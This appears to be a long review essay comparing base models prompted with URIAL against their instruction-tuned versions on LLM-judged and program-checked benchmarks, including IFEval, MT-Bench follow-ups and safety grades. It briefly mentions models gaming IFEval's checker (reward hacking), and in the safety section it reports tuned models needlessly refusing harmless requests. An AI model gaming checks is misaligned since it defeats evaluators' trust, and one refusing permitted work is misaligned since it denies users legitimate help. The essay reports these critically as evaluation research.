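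The shifted answers are the clearest evidence that style is not enough. That prompt contained all of URIAL's polished answers word for word, but placed each under the wrong question. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored nearly two points lower with it than with the correct order, and well below its score with no examples. With six examples instead of three, the same shift lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. A likely reason is that the prompt showed an assistant answering a different question from the one asked, and the base model continued the pattern.

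GPT-4 gave lower scores when the replies became much worse in some way, which limits the claim that style can sway its judgments. But Zhao and colleagues altered the examples, not the replies, so their experiment cannot measure how much extra credit GPT-4 gives a polished reply that addresses the question but gets some of it wrong. Wu and Aji's long answers with minor errors are closer to that case.

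### Whether newer judges have the same preferences

Most of the judges in these experiments are versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Feuer and colleagues compared four judges, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style tracked the overall score almost perfectly for all four, so the improvement in models over that year had not visibly changed the pattern.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces SciStyleBench, which pairs descriptions of the same scientific idea written in different styles, so any difference in score must come from presentation or chance. The tests found that LLM judges do respond to writing style. The paper also describes an add-on that identifies stylistic features in a text and warns the judge about them. Assessing research ideas is a different task from grading an assistant's replies, and the promise of an idea is harder to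 verify than a fact such as whether Facebook changed its name. The result is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away, but it doesn't show how large the problem would be on just-eval-instruct today.

### The case for LLM judges

Defenders of LLM judges can point to their agreement with people. Annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, and a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena is close to the maximum of 1. Feuer and colleagues, who criticised the judges, still found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena among eight leading models.

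Defenders of LLM judges can also argue that a preference for clear, detailed replies is not a mistake. Readers like structure, and a friendly explanation may be more useful than a bare list of correct terms. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first because they had found similar preferences in people. Dubois and colleagues added a length control only when the leaderboard showed that model developers could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

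This is a good defence of the judge as a predictor of what people choose, but a weaker defence of the factuality grade. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short, correct ones, and Gudibande and colleagues' workers failed to notice a large gap in knowledge. Comparing judges with people cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Dubois and colleagues accept Chatbot Arena only as a "silver standard" because its users may attend to surface features. Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other.

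Like the agreement figures on MT-Bench, high rank correlations are weaker evidence about two models that share a base model and differ mainly in style.

Liu and colleagues found that, among 15 tuned models, those that wrote better answers were also better judges, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval's. This suggests that judging will improve as models do. But both rankings relied on GPT-4o's verdicts, so any preference it has for style could have affected both. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower correlation on AlpacaEval, the largest source of prompts for just-eval-instruct, to its more open-ended instructions, which make verdicts less objective.

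Judges may also favour their own kind of writing. URIAL's examples imitate ChatGPT, and both of Lin and colleagues' judges came from OpenAI. Dubois and colleagues found that three judges ranked five models in the same order on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large gave its own replies a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, but it still ranked itself below GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Self-preference therefore looks too small to reorder models that are far apart, but a 13-point difference would easily decide whether a prompted base model or its tuned version scored higher.

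In a fairer comparison, a human or machine editor would rewrite both models' replies in one plain style and at about the same length, and someone would check that no claim was lost or added. A judge from a third developer could then grade the original and rewritten replies, grading accuracy in a separate request and using reference answers where they exist. If the prompted base model's lead disappeared in the rewritten set, style had produced it. If Llama-2-7B's factuality grade stayed near 4.16, the prompt had drawn out more of what the model knew.

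## Everyday questions, checkable tasks and explicit constraints

How far a prompted base model trails its tuned version on a benchmark depends partly on the mix of everyday questions, checkable tasks and explicit constraints. A request for tips on sleeping better has thousands of acceptable answers, and a model that writes fluent lists will usually produce one. A request for the total price of ten books has only one correct answer. A request for sleep tips in three sentences without commas leaves the advice open but fixes the form.

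### Eight categories of question

Zhao and colleagues broke down their MT-Bench results by category. The published averages pool the first answers with the follow-ups, on which prompted base models do worse. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.35 | 6.40 | 2.05 |
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.25 |
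| Reasoning | 3.95 | 5.70 | 1.75 |
| Extraction (finding facts in a text) | 5.95 | 8.78 | 2.83 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 9.00 | 9.80 | 0.80 |
| Roleplay | 6.95 | 9.00 | 2.05 |
| Science and technology | 8.00 | 8.60 | 0.60 |
| Writing | 7.60 | 9.20 | 1.60 |

Answers in the top four categories are mostly right or wrong, and the two models' scores there differ by an average of 2.47 points. The other four categories are more open-ended, and the average difference is 1.26. MT-Bench gives the two groups equal weight, so the overall gap is 1.87. If only one question in ten came from the first group, the gap would be about 1.38.

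The gap on open-ended questions is smaller partly because the prompted base model had less room to improve there. It averaged 7.89 on those four categories, 2.11 points below the maximum, and the tuned version gained 60% of those points. On the checkable categories, the base model was 5.63 points below the maximum, and the tuned version gained 44% of those points. Relative to the room for improvement, tuning helped more on the open-ended questions.

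Llama-3.1-8B is also not typical of all nine pairs. The next table gives the tuned version's average lead in each group.

| Base model | Checkable categories | Open-ended categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
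| Mixtral-8x22B | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-Base | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Only the three Llama 3 models show a much larger gap on checkable questions. GPT-4-Base shows the reverse pattern. It scored 5.93 on the humanities, where GPT-4 scored 9.95, but came within 0.82 points of GPT-4 in mathematics. Follow-up questions probably account for much of this, because GPT-4-Base trails by 2.49 points overall but only 1.00 on the first turn. This cannot be confirmed from the category averages, which combine both turns.

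Prompted Mistral-7B-v0.1 scores nearly the same as its tuned version in both groups, but it leads by 1.00 on extraction and trails by 1.40 on reasoning. With 20 grades per category, differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

Chance also affects the group averages. If single grades have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the difference between two gaps in the same row has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.1 points. The contrasts for the Llama 3 models and GPT-4-Base, between 1.2 and 1.4 points, are only slightly larger. The true margin is probably wider, because a question and its follow-up are related. MT-Bench therefore gives some evidence that everyday questions hide a difference, but mainly from one family of models.

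### Rules that a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints. It has 541 prompts, and a fixed program checks the replies, so it needs no human graders or LLM judge. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) lists keywords, JSON formatting and a specified language among its constraints. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that add rules such as "use only lowercase" to an ordinary request for an explanation.

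A prompt of this kind might be "Explain why the sky is blue, using only lowercase letters and no commas." The program checks only for capital letters and commas. A correct explanation that opens with "Hello!" fails because of the capital letter, while the false explanation "the sky is blue because it reflects the sea" passes. An IFEval score therefore measures how well a model follows such rules, not the quality of its explanations.

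Researchers report both prompt-level accuracy, the share of replies that follow every rule in the prompt, and instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual rules followed. If two prompts contain two rules each, and a model follows both rules in one reply but only one in the other, its prompt-level accuracy is 50% and its instruction-level accuracy is 75%. Each measure has a strict version and a loose one, which allows minor differences in the reply. Many papers average all four figures.

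IFBench (2025) is a harder test of the same kind, with 300 prompts. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), it has 58 types of constraint, each with a checking function, compared with 25 types in IFEval.

Even a weak model can score well above zero on IFEval, because a reply can follow a rule by accident. In *DIAL* (2026), models met the constraints on about 10% of IFEval's prompts even when the constraints were left out of the prompts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained a copy of Olmo 3 7B from random weights, without pretraining. It scored 26.6% on IFEval but 1.1% on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. An IFEval score of 25% or 30% may therefore reflect very little understanding of instructions.

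### Base models on IFEval, with and without a prompt

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested the same Llama 2 models on just-eval-instruct and IFEval. They drew 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests from just-eval-instruct and had GPT-4o grade the replies. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.83 out of 5 and beat Llama-2-70B-chat, while the smaller prompted models did worse than their chat versions. Lin and colleagues had found similar results with older judges.

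On IFEval, every prompted model was well behind. The table gives the average of the four accuracy figures, in percent.

| Version of Llama 2 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare | 26.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Base model with URIAL | 20.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Base model with its best prompt on just-eval-instruct | 18.7 | 22.6 | 33.9 |
| SFT on LIMA's 1,000 examples | 21.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
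| SFT on about 56,000 Alpaca examples | 27.4 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-chat | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 14.4 points below the chat model, although it had beaten the same model on the judged sample. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference in strict prompt-level accuracy (22.2% versus 36.4%) is about five times its standard error over 541 prompts. Even the 7B chat model scored 10.4 points higher than the 70B base model with URIAL.

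URIAL made the two smaller base models worse at following rules than they were with no prompt. Huang and colleagues do not break the scores down by type of rule, so the reason is uncertain. The sample answers may have led the models to use a fixed form, with a greeting, a numbered list and a closing offer of help, even when the request ruled it out. A base model without URIAL may also gain some points by accident. Huang and colleagues show one producing meaningless repetition, which could still contain a required keyword.

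They had also tried other layouts, rules and example answers, and picked the prompt with the best grades on just-eval-instruct for each model size. For the 7B and 13B models, this prompt scored lower on IFEval than standard URIAL, so choosing a prompt by its judged scores would have made these models slightly worse at following constraints.

The SFT rows show that changing the weights is not enough by itself. Models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored about the same as models prompted with URIAL, while training on the larger Alpaca collection, written by GPT-4, brought the 70B model within two points of Llama-2-chat. The amount of data may matter, although the two collections also differ in content. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared full training sets with smaller, selected ones. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full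 set gave the best IFEval score in all four settings.

Huang and colleagues ran the 70B model in a compressed 4-bit form, and their prompted models did worse on MT-Bench than in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 6.34 on the first turn, compared with 7.61 in Zhao's tests, and it trailed the chat model instead of leading it. Better settings might narrow the IFEval gap as well, but only a large improvement would close it.

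### What newer base models can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested newer models, SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. Most of their experiments used base models from before mid-training, which avoids much of the doubt about instruction data. They asked how long a program must be to make a given model reach a certain score. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. Its length ranges from very short for a prompt to very long for a full set of new weights.

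The shortest programs were mostly prompts, including a version of URIAL with an explanation of the task and two examples, and they brought only modest gains. The researchers plot the IFEval scores for these prompts without giving numbers, but their other results limit how high those scores could be. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B remained far below their best scores with programs of 100,000 bits (about 12.5 kilobytes), and a prompt of URIAL's length takes up only about 4 kilobytes as plain text. Olmo 3 7B reached 68.5% with much longer programs, so the base model could learn to follow the rules, but a short prompt was not enough to make it do so.

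Mathematics gave a different result. Without help, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits, within the range where prompts did best, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Far longer programs added little, and 78.4% was close to the best score the researchers could reach. A bare base model can thus score poorly in mathematics largely because it doesn't present its answers in the expected form, which a prompt can fix.

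Post-training still helped on both tests, raising SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. But its developers had post-trained it on problems based on GSM8K and constraints based on IFEval's rules, as AI2 had with Olmo 3, so both tuned models had been trained on the kinds of task used to test them.

IFBench could help here, because its constraints go beyond those of IFEval. A tuned model that had only practised IFEval's rules should lose much of its lead on IFBench. No IFBench score for a base model with URIAL appears to have been published yet. Even with new rules, a model can still learn to satisfy the checking program instead of the user. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) is about this problem.

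Researchers still use IFEval in 2026. *DIAL* and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* report it alongside IFBench. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of its own models, and uses IFEval to avoid the pitfalls of an LLM judge. It runs all models with IFEval's default settings, so its base-model scores are best treated as results without extra prompting.

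### Checkable tasks that favour the base model

Tuned models do not score highest on every test with checkable answers. On Natural Questions, the test of short factual questions, Huang and colleagues found that the bare Llama-2-70B answered 42.2% correctly, the same model with URIAL 34.3%, and Llama-2-70B-chat 29.4%. The 7B models ranked in the same order, at 30.7%, 27.5% and 18.6%.

The scoring rule explains at least part of this. It counts an answer as correct only if the right words appear in the first sentence. A base model that names the right city and then rambles is marked correct, while an assistant that first thanks the user for an interesting question is marked wrong, even if it names the city in the next sentence. Huang and colleagues conclude that alignment, by prompt or by training, reduces a model's ability to use its knowledge, but some of the measured loss may only reflect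 longer introductions.

One test of tool use graded separate steps such as planning, choosing a tool and reviewing the result. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 46.9 and the chat model 41.3, but at 7B the chat model led by 31.1 to 28.0. The test used only 100 samples, and the layout of the prompt had a large effect. On the instruction-following part, the 7B base model scored 4.1 with URIAL's standard headings and marks and 31.9 without them. Grading by a program that expects an exact format can penalize a model for punctuation, in the same way that an LLM judge's score can be raised by tone.

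Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, designed a test around the base model's task of predicting the next word. They cut off sentences from scientific papers just before a technical term and checked how high the model ranked the missing word. For example, one text stops at "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay", from the reinforcement learning method experience replay.

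Instruction tuning generally made the predictions worse across six model families and four fields, though by widely varying amounts. Sharma and colleagues regard the format as fair because both kinds of model learned to predict text during pretraining. But post-training teaches a model to answer people instead of continuing documents, so a worse prediction does not necessarily mean that it has forgotten the term. A benchmark of unfinished sentences can favour base models, just as one of formatting rules can favour assistants.

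### Harder requests from users

Everyday questions and artificial rules leave out much of what people ask of assistants, such as finding the fault in a long program or planning a project under several conditions. Arena-Hard and WildBench are meant to cover such requests, and WildBench takes its difficult prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Both use LLM judges, so the judges' preferences still affect the scores.

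No one appears to have published scores on either benchmark for a base model with URIAL alongside its tuned version, but scores without URIAL exist. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3-8B before and after SFT on various datasets. The table shows four of the results, with strict prompt-level accuracy for IFEval.

| Training data for Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | IFEval |
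|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 0.31% | 1.78 | 16.26% |
| ShareGPT | 9.89% | 6.49% | 6.34 | 38.52% |
| Magpie | 23.62% | 13.98% | 6.26 | 33.83% |
| WebR-Pro | 34.36% | 31.10% | 7.57 | 43.79% |

The bare model's 0.31% on Arena-Hard is weak evidence of how the same model would do with a good prompt. Its MT-Bench score was 1.78, close to the minimum of 1, whereas Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on the first turn in tests by Zhao and colleagues, also without example answers. The models are not identical and Jiang's score may include follow-ups, but most of the difference probably comes from the prompt layout and generation settings. Using the bare score as the baseline would credit post-training with improvements that a few headings and a repetition penalty can produce.

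The two middle rows show that the judge can prefer a model that does worse on checkable tests, a pattern Feuer and colleagues also found on Arena-Hard. ShareGPT consists of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Magpie of examples generated by a tuned Llama 3 model. The Magpie version scored more than twice as high as the ShareGPT version on Arena-Hard, but the ShareGPT version followed the rules more often on IFEval.

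A simple program cannot check some constraints, such as writing in the style of a detective novel. FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, starts with a plain request, adds up to five constraints one at a time, and uses a language model to judge those that a program cannot check. A test of this design could show how many constraints a prompted base model can follow at once, and whether its tuned version can follow more. It would again need an LLM judge, but the judge would answer a narrower question than how good the whole reply is.

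### Harmful requests and needless refusals

The safety grades on just-eval-instruct come from 200 openly harmful requests. Mistral-7B with eight examples scored 5.00 on them, so it made practically no errors. If a model handles all 200 correctly, the statistical rule of three suggests that its true failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1.5%, but the rate could be higher on other kinds of request.

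A user who wants harmful help can disguise the purpose of the request. URIAL's prompt includes a sample refusal, and a base model can refuse an openly harmful request by continuing that pattern, but a disguised request may look more like the prompt's harmless examples. Makers of tuned assistants can train them on many varied cases, so one would expect them to resist disguised requests better, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured this. Zhao and colleagues left safety out of their comparison.

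Huang and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to safety on open requests. The table gives GPT-4o's grades for the Llama 2 base models.

| Prompt | Safety, 7B | Helpfulness, 7B | Safety, 70B | Helpfulness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 1.47 | 2.68 | 1.74 | 3.11 |
| Layout and rules | 3.19 | 3.34 | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| Layout and examples | 4.75 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 4.88 |
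| Layout, rules and examples | 4.97 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

The examples improved safety more than the rules did, though the rules alone produced most of the improvement in the 70B model. Without either, both models complied with most harmful requests. The safety of in-context alignment therefore depends on text that anyone who controls the prompt can delete, while a tuned assistant still refuses at least some harmful requests without a system prompt.

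For the 7B model, adding the rules to the examples raised safety by 0.22 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.24. This trade-off was weaker for the 13B model and absent for the 70B model. A small model may apply a rule against harmful content even to requests that only sound harmful.

Tuned models can also refuse harmless requests, as Llama-2-70B-chat did when asked to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. A safety grade cannot reveal this fault, because a model that refused everything would score 5 on all 200 harmful requests. The helpfulness grade penalises needless refusals on the 800 ordinary prompts, but few of those prompts are likely to sound dangerous. A stricter test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words, such as a question about killing weeds, and count wrong answers to both. Such a test could show that a prompted base model is both less safe and more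 useful than its tuned version.

The system prompt that Meta recommends for Llama-2-chat may add to the problem. Lin and colleagues used it in their comparison, whereas Huang and colleagues ran the chat models with and without it. It lowered the 7B chat model's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.54 to 5.54 and the 70B chat model's share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 29.4% to 18.0%. Huang and colleagues did not count refusals, so longer introductions could explain some of the drop. Lin and colleagues' comparison may well have underrated the tuned 7B model. The 70B chat model, however, lost only 0.04 points on MT-Bench's first turn, and the prompted 70B base model beat it on the just-eval-instruct sample even when the chat model ran without the system prompt.

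## What the second turn reveals

People often follow an assistant's answer with another request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *MINT* that about 73% of 94,000 ChatGPT conversations in a public collection had more than one turn. The share may be lower in everyday use, since people probably post long conversations more readily than quick questions. Tests of prompted base models have mostly stopped at the first reply. The main exception is the MT-Bench retest by Zhao and colleagues, which also graded replies to follow-up requests.

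### What a follow-up demands

Zhou and colleagues print a test conversation with LIMA in which the user asks a scientist who has just invented a time machine where to travel first, then writes, "Could you turn it into a fictional essay?" The model has to identify "it" as the previous answer, keep the destination, and write a story instead of an explanation. Later messages ask for a title, a rewrite that describes the Moon landing, and a one-sentence summary. LIMA, whose training data contained only single exchanges, stayed on the subject but revised little. The essay, the rewrite and the summary all begin with almost the same sentence as the first answer.

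The layout of the URIAL prompt creates an additional difficulty for a base model. Lin and colleagues handle a conversation by adding each finished exchange to the prompt as another example. The follow-up then appears under the next query heading, after three sample exchanges that are unrelated to one another and the one exchange it depends on. All four have the same format, so a base model that continues the pattern may treat the follow-up as a new question.

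### Nine pairs on the second turn

The table gives the second-turn scores and the tuned version's lead on each turn. A negative lead means the prompted base model scored higher.

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version | Tuned lead, second turn | Tuned lead, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.91 | 5.91 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.61 | 7.03 | 0.42 | −0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
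| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.65 | 7.42 | 2.77 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.09 | 8.51 | 3.42 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.31 | 7.73 | 2.42 | 1.32 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.14 | 8.25 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.04 | 9.03 | 3.99 | 1.00 |

The tuned version leads in all nine pairs. Its average lead is 0.84 points on the first turn and 2.04 points on the second.

Between the first turn and the second, the prompted base models lost 1.8 points on average and the tuned models lost 0.6. Since both kinds of model lost points, some of the loss probably comes from harder follow-up questions, but the remaining 1.2 points are specific to the prompted base models.

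If chance alone decided each pair, all nine would favour the same side only once in 256 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pairs share the same questions and judge, and several models are closely related. The leads over Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 are also small enough that each, on its own, could be due to chance. They still matter for the near-tie, because these are the two pairs in which the prompted base model led on the first turn. On the usual MT-Bench score, the mean of both turns, the tuned version leads Llama-2-70B by 7.20 to 7.11 and Mistral-7B-v0.1 by 6.85 to 6.67.

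A high first-turn score did not reliably predict a high second-turn score. GPT-4-Base ranked second of the nine prompted models on the first turn but seventh on the second, behind three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B scored slightly higher than Llama-2-70B on the first turn but 1.52 points lower on the second.

### A conversation about a cocktail

In the original URIAL paper, Lin and colleagues ask whether the method can handle several turns and answer "Yes!" Their evidence is one ungraded conversation with Llama-2-7B. The user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe, asks how to make it more special, says thank you, and then asks for a name for the drink.

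The replies are coherent and correctly take "this drink" to mean the Bloody Mary. The reply to the thanks is suitably short. But three of the four replies open with "Hello!", as URIAL's sample answers do. The model's tips for a special version include ice cubes and a stalk of celery, which were already in the recipe, and it suggests beef broth as a type of tomato juice. Seven of its ten names for the drink contain "Bloody Mary", and one is simply "The Bloody Mary".

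The conversation shows that a prompted base model can use earlier context, but not how often it does so. Lin and colleagues infer that assistants may owe much of their conversational ability to the base model. The user's requests were also easy, since none required the model to rewrite a text or follow a new rule. On MT-Bench's follow-ups, which include such requests, the same base model with URIAL scored 3.91, the lowest of the nine.

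### How much of the drop comes from the prompt

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the base models did badly on follow-ups because URIAL contains only single exchanges. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, they tried every subset of URIAL's three examples. Using more examples raised the first-turn score but lowered the second-turn score. When they added single-turn examples from SkillMix, the second-turn score kept falling, to below the base model's score with no examples.

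Leaving out the examples does not solve the problem either. Without them, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 5.68 on the second turn and Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.17, still 1.53 and 2.56 points behind their tuned versions. URIAL's examples changed these scores by less than 0.15. Bad examples can make follow-ups worse, but the base models had trouble with follow-ups even without examples.

The tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 shows what the prompt does to a model that can already converse. The table gives second-turn scores.

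| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Without URIAL | With URIAL | Effect of URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.68 | 5.55 | −0.13 |
| Tuned version | 7.18 | 6.48 | −0.70 |
| Advantage of the tuned version | 1.50 | 0.93 | |

URIAL lowered the tuned model's score by 0.34 on the first turn and by twice as much on the second. The tuned model scored 7.15 with the rules alone, so the examples caused the drop. The usual comparison gives a gap of 1.63 points, of which about 0.70 would disappear if the tuned model were also prompted with URIAL.

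One odd result suggests that a model closely follows the exchanges in its context. When the prompt contained URIAL's questions without their answers, the tuned model scored only 4.29 on the first turn but 6.06 on the second. Zhao and colleagues explain that the confusion eased because, by the second turn, the context contained one complete exchange, the model's own.

### Two-turn examples

If the single-turn examples in the prompt cause part of the problem, two-turn examples should help. Zhao and colleagues took random single-turn examples from SkillMix and had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each. They added these two-turn conversations to a prompt containing URIAL's own examples, sometimes with lines separating the single-turn examples from the two-turn ones. They also tested URIAL's three examples extended to two turns.

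The description of the experiment makes clear that GPT-4o wrote the second turns of the examples and that the base models answered MT-Bench themselves. The phrase "second-turn answers for all methods" in the caption of their results could otherwise mean that GPT-4o answered the test questions. The scores for ordinary URIAL are also identical to those in the main comparison, where no examples had a second turn.

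| Prompt (second-turn scores) | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL's examples extended to two turns | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 5.88 | 6.43 |
| The same, with separating lines | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and six two-turn examples | 5.89 | 6.26 |
| The same, with separating lines | 5.78 | 6.33 |
| Tuned version, no URIAL | 7.21 | 7.73 |

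For Llama-3.1-8B, every two-turn prompt added about a point or more, and the best one closed 58% of the gap to the tuned version. Mistral-7B-v0.2's gains were smaller and less consistent, and its best prompt closed 46% of the gap. Going from three two-turn examples to six helped neither model much and sometimes hurt.

With the best prompt, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B still leads its base model by 1.02 points on the second turn, compared with 1.05 on the first. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the lead is 0.90 on the second turn and 0.86 on the first. So for these two models, the prompted base model's extra weakness on follow-ups nearly disappears when the examples in the prompt include a follow-up, but the first-turn gap remains. This comparison uses the best of several prompts on only 80 questions, so it probably makes the base models look slightly better than they are. The experiment did not include Llama-3-70B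 or GPT-4-Base, which have the largest second-turn gaps.

### Fine-tuning on single exchanges

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the two base models on between 3 and 4,000 SkillMix examples. Although every example was a single exchange, fine-tuning improved the second-turn scores, and with enough examples Mistral-7B-v0.2 came close to its official tuned version. By contrast, putting the same kind of data in the prompt made follow-up answers worse.

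Askell and colleagues used counting to illustrate a difference between prompting and fine-tuning that suggests an explanation. A prompt made of unrelated exchanges makes another unrelated exchange more likely. When a user asks a fine-tuned model a follow-up, the context contains only the current conversation, so the model has no series of unrelated exchanges to imitate.

LIMA's results show that single exchanges are also limited as training data. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with the original LIMA and labelled each reply as excellent, a pass or a fail. In six of the conversations, LIMA failed to do what the user asked at some point in the first three exchanges. The researchers then wrote ten conversations, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and added all 30 to the 1,000 training examples. They trained a new version from the same base model and repeated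 the conversations with the same prompts.

| | LIMA, single exchanges only | LIMA with 30 conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 42 | 46 |
| Excellent | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed | 15 (36%) | 1 (2%) |

The new version was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three. The original LIMA failed only 6 of 50 single prompts (12%) when the researchers labelled its answers the same way. Its failure rate was about three times as high in conversation, although the prompts were different.

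Zhou and colleagues conclude that the base model learned to converse during pretraining and that a little further training brought out the ability. The small number of added examples and the success of two-turn examples in a prompt both support this conclusion. But ten conversations are a small sample. And because LIMA was fine-tuned, the result does not show that a prompt would have worked as well.

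### A follow-up depends on the first answer

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a single follow-up, so it cannot show what happens on the fifth or tenth turn. Its second-turn scores also depend on what each model wrote first. If a base model writes a story with a weak plot and the user asks for a new ending, it must build on that plot, while the tuned model builds on a better one. Part of the second-turn gap then carries over from the first turn. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored slightly higher on the first turn and lost that lead on the second.

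Even a good earlier reply can make a later one worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. On real conversations, the models often did as well when one-sentence summaries replaced their earlier replies. All four models in the study were tuned, including GPT-5.2, so reliance on old answers is not limited to base models. The study also found that 36.4% of later user messages made sense on their own, and a single-turn test covers that part of a conversation reasonably well.

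The repetition penalty, which Zhao and colleagues applied only to the base models, may further hurt those models' second-turn performance. Many implementations also penalize words from earlier in the conversation, which a model needs to reuse when asked to rewrite its last answer. The published tests without the penalty cover only the first turn, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The design of *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) would remove the dependence on the first answer. *TurnWise* starts with an AlpacaEval prompt and places related questions before it, for up to eight user messages in total. A version of GPT-4 writes all the earlier replies, so every tested model sees the same conversation. The last request makes sense without the earlier ones. A judge, GPT-4.1, then compares the model's final reply with GPT-4's reply to the same request asked alone. In a second measure,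 the judge compares the final reply with the model's own single-turn reply, and a score below 50% means the conversation made the answer worse.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 for versions of Olmo 3 7B, and plain win rates for the comparison with the model's own replies.

| Post-training of Olmo 3 7B | Single-turn, against GPT-4 | Multi-turn, against GPT-4 | Multi-turn, against its own single-turn replies |
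|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.9% | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| SFT with 10,000 added conversations | 25.1% | 24.1% | 42.9% |
| SFT and DPO on single-turn data | 42.8% | 37.4% | 35.0% |
| SFT and DPO with 20,000 added conversations | 44.7% | 43.4% | 44.2% |

The single-turn test clearly hides a difference between the models in the first two rows, which are 1.2 points apart on single requests and 14.1 points apart in conversation. The added training also lowered the second model's IFEval score by 4.6 points and its MMLU score by 5.3 points. Adding the conversations during DPO left those scores almost unchanged.

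Graf and colleagues tested only tuned models, so nobody knows how a base model with URIAL would do. Their design might overstate its ability, because GPT-4's earlier replies would serve as up to seven more examples of good answers. A fairer version would record the first answers of both the base model and a tuned model, then test each model on the same follow-up twice, once after each answer. If the base model did much better after the tuned model's first answer than after its own, its own first answer had been making its second one worse.

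### Longer and harder conversations

Tuned assistants also struggle with long conversations. In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tested frontier models on conversations that require them to follow instructions, pick out the relevant earlier context and reason about it, all at once. The models had near-perfect scores on older multi-turn tests, but the best model here, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 41.4%. Newer models have since replaced it, so the figure mainly shows how much difficulty the older tests failed to measure.

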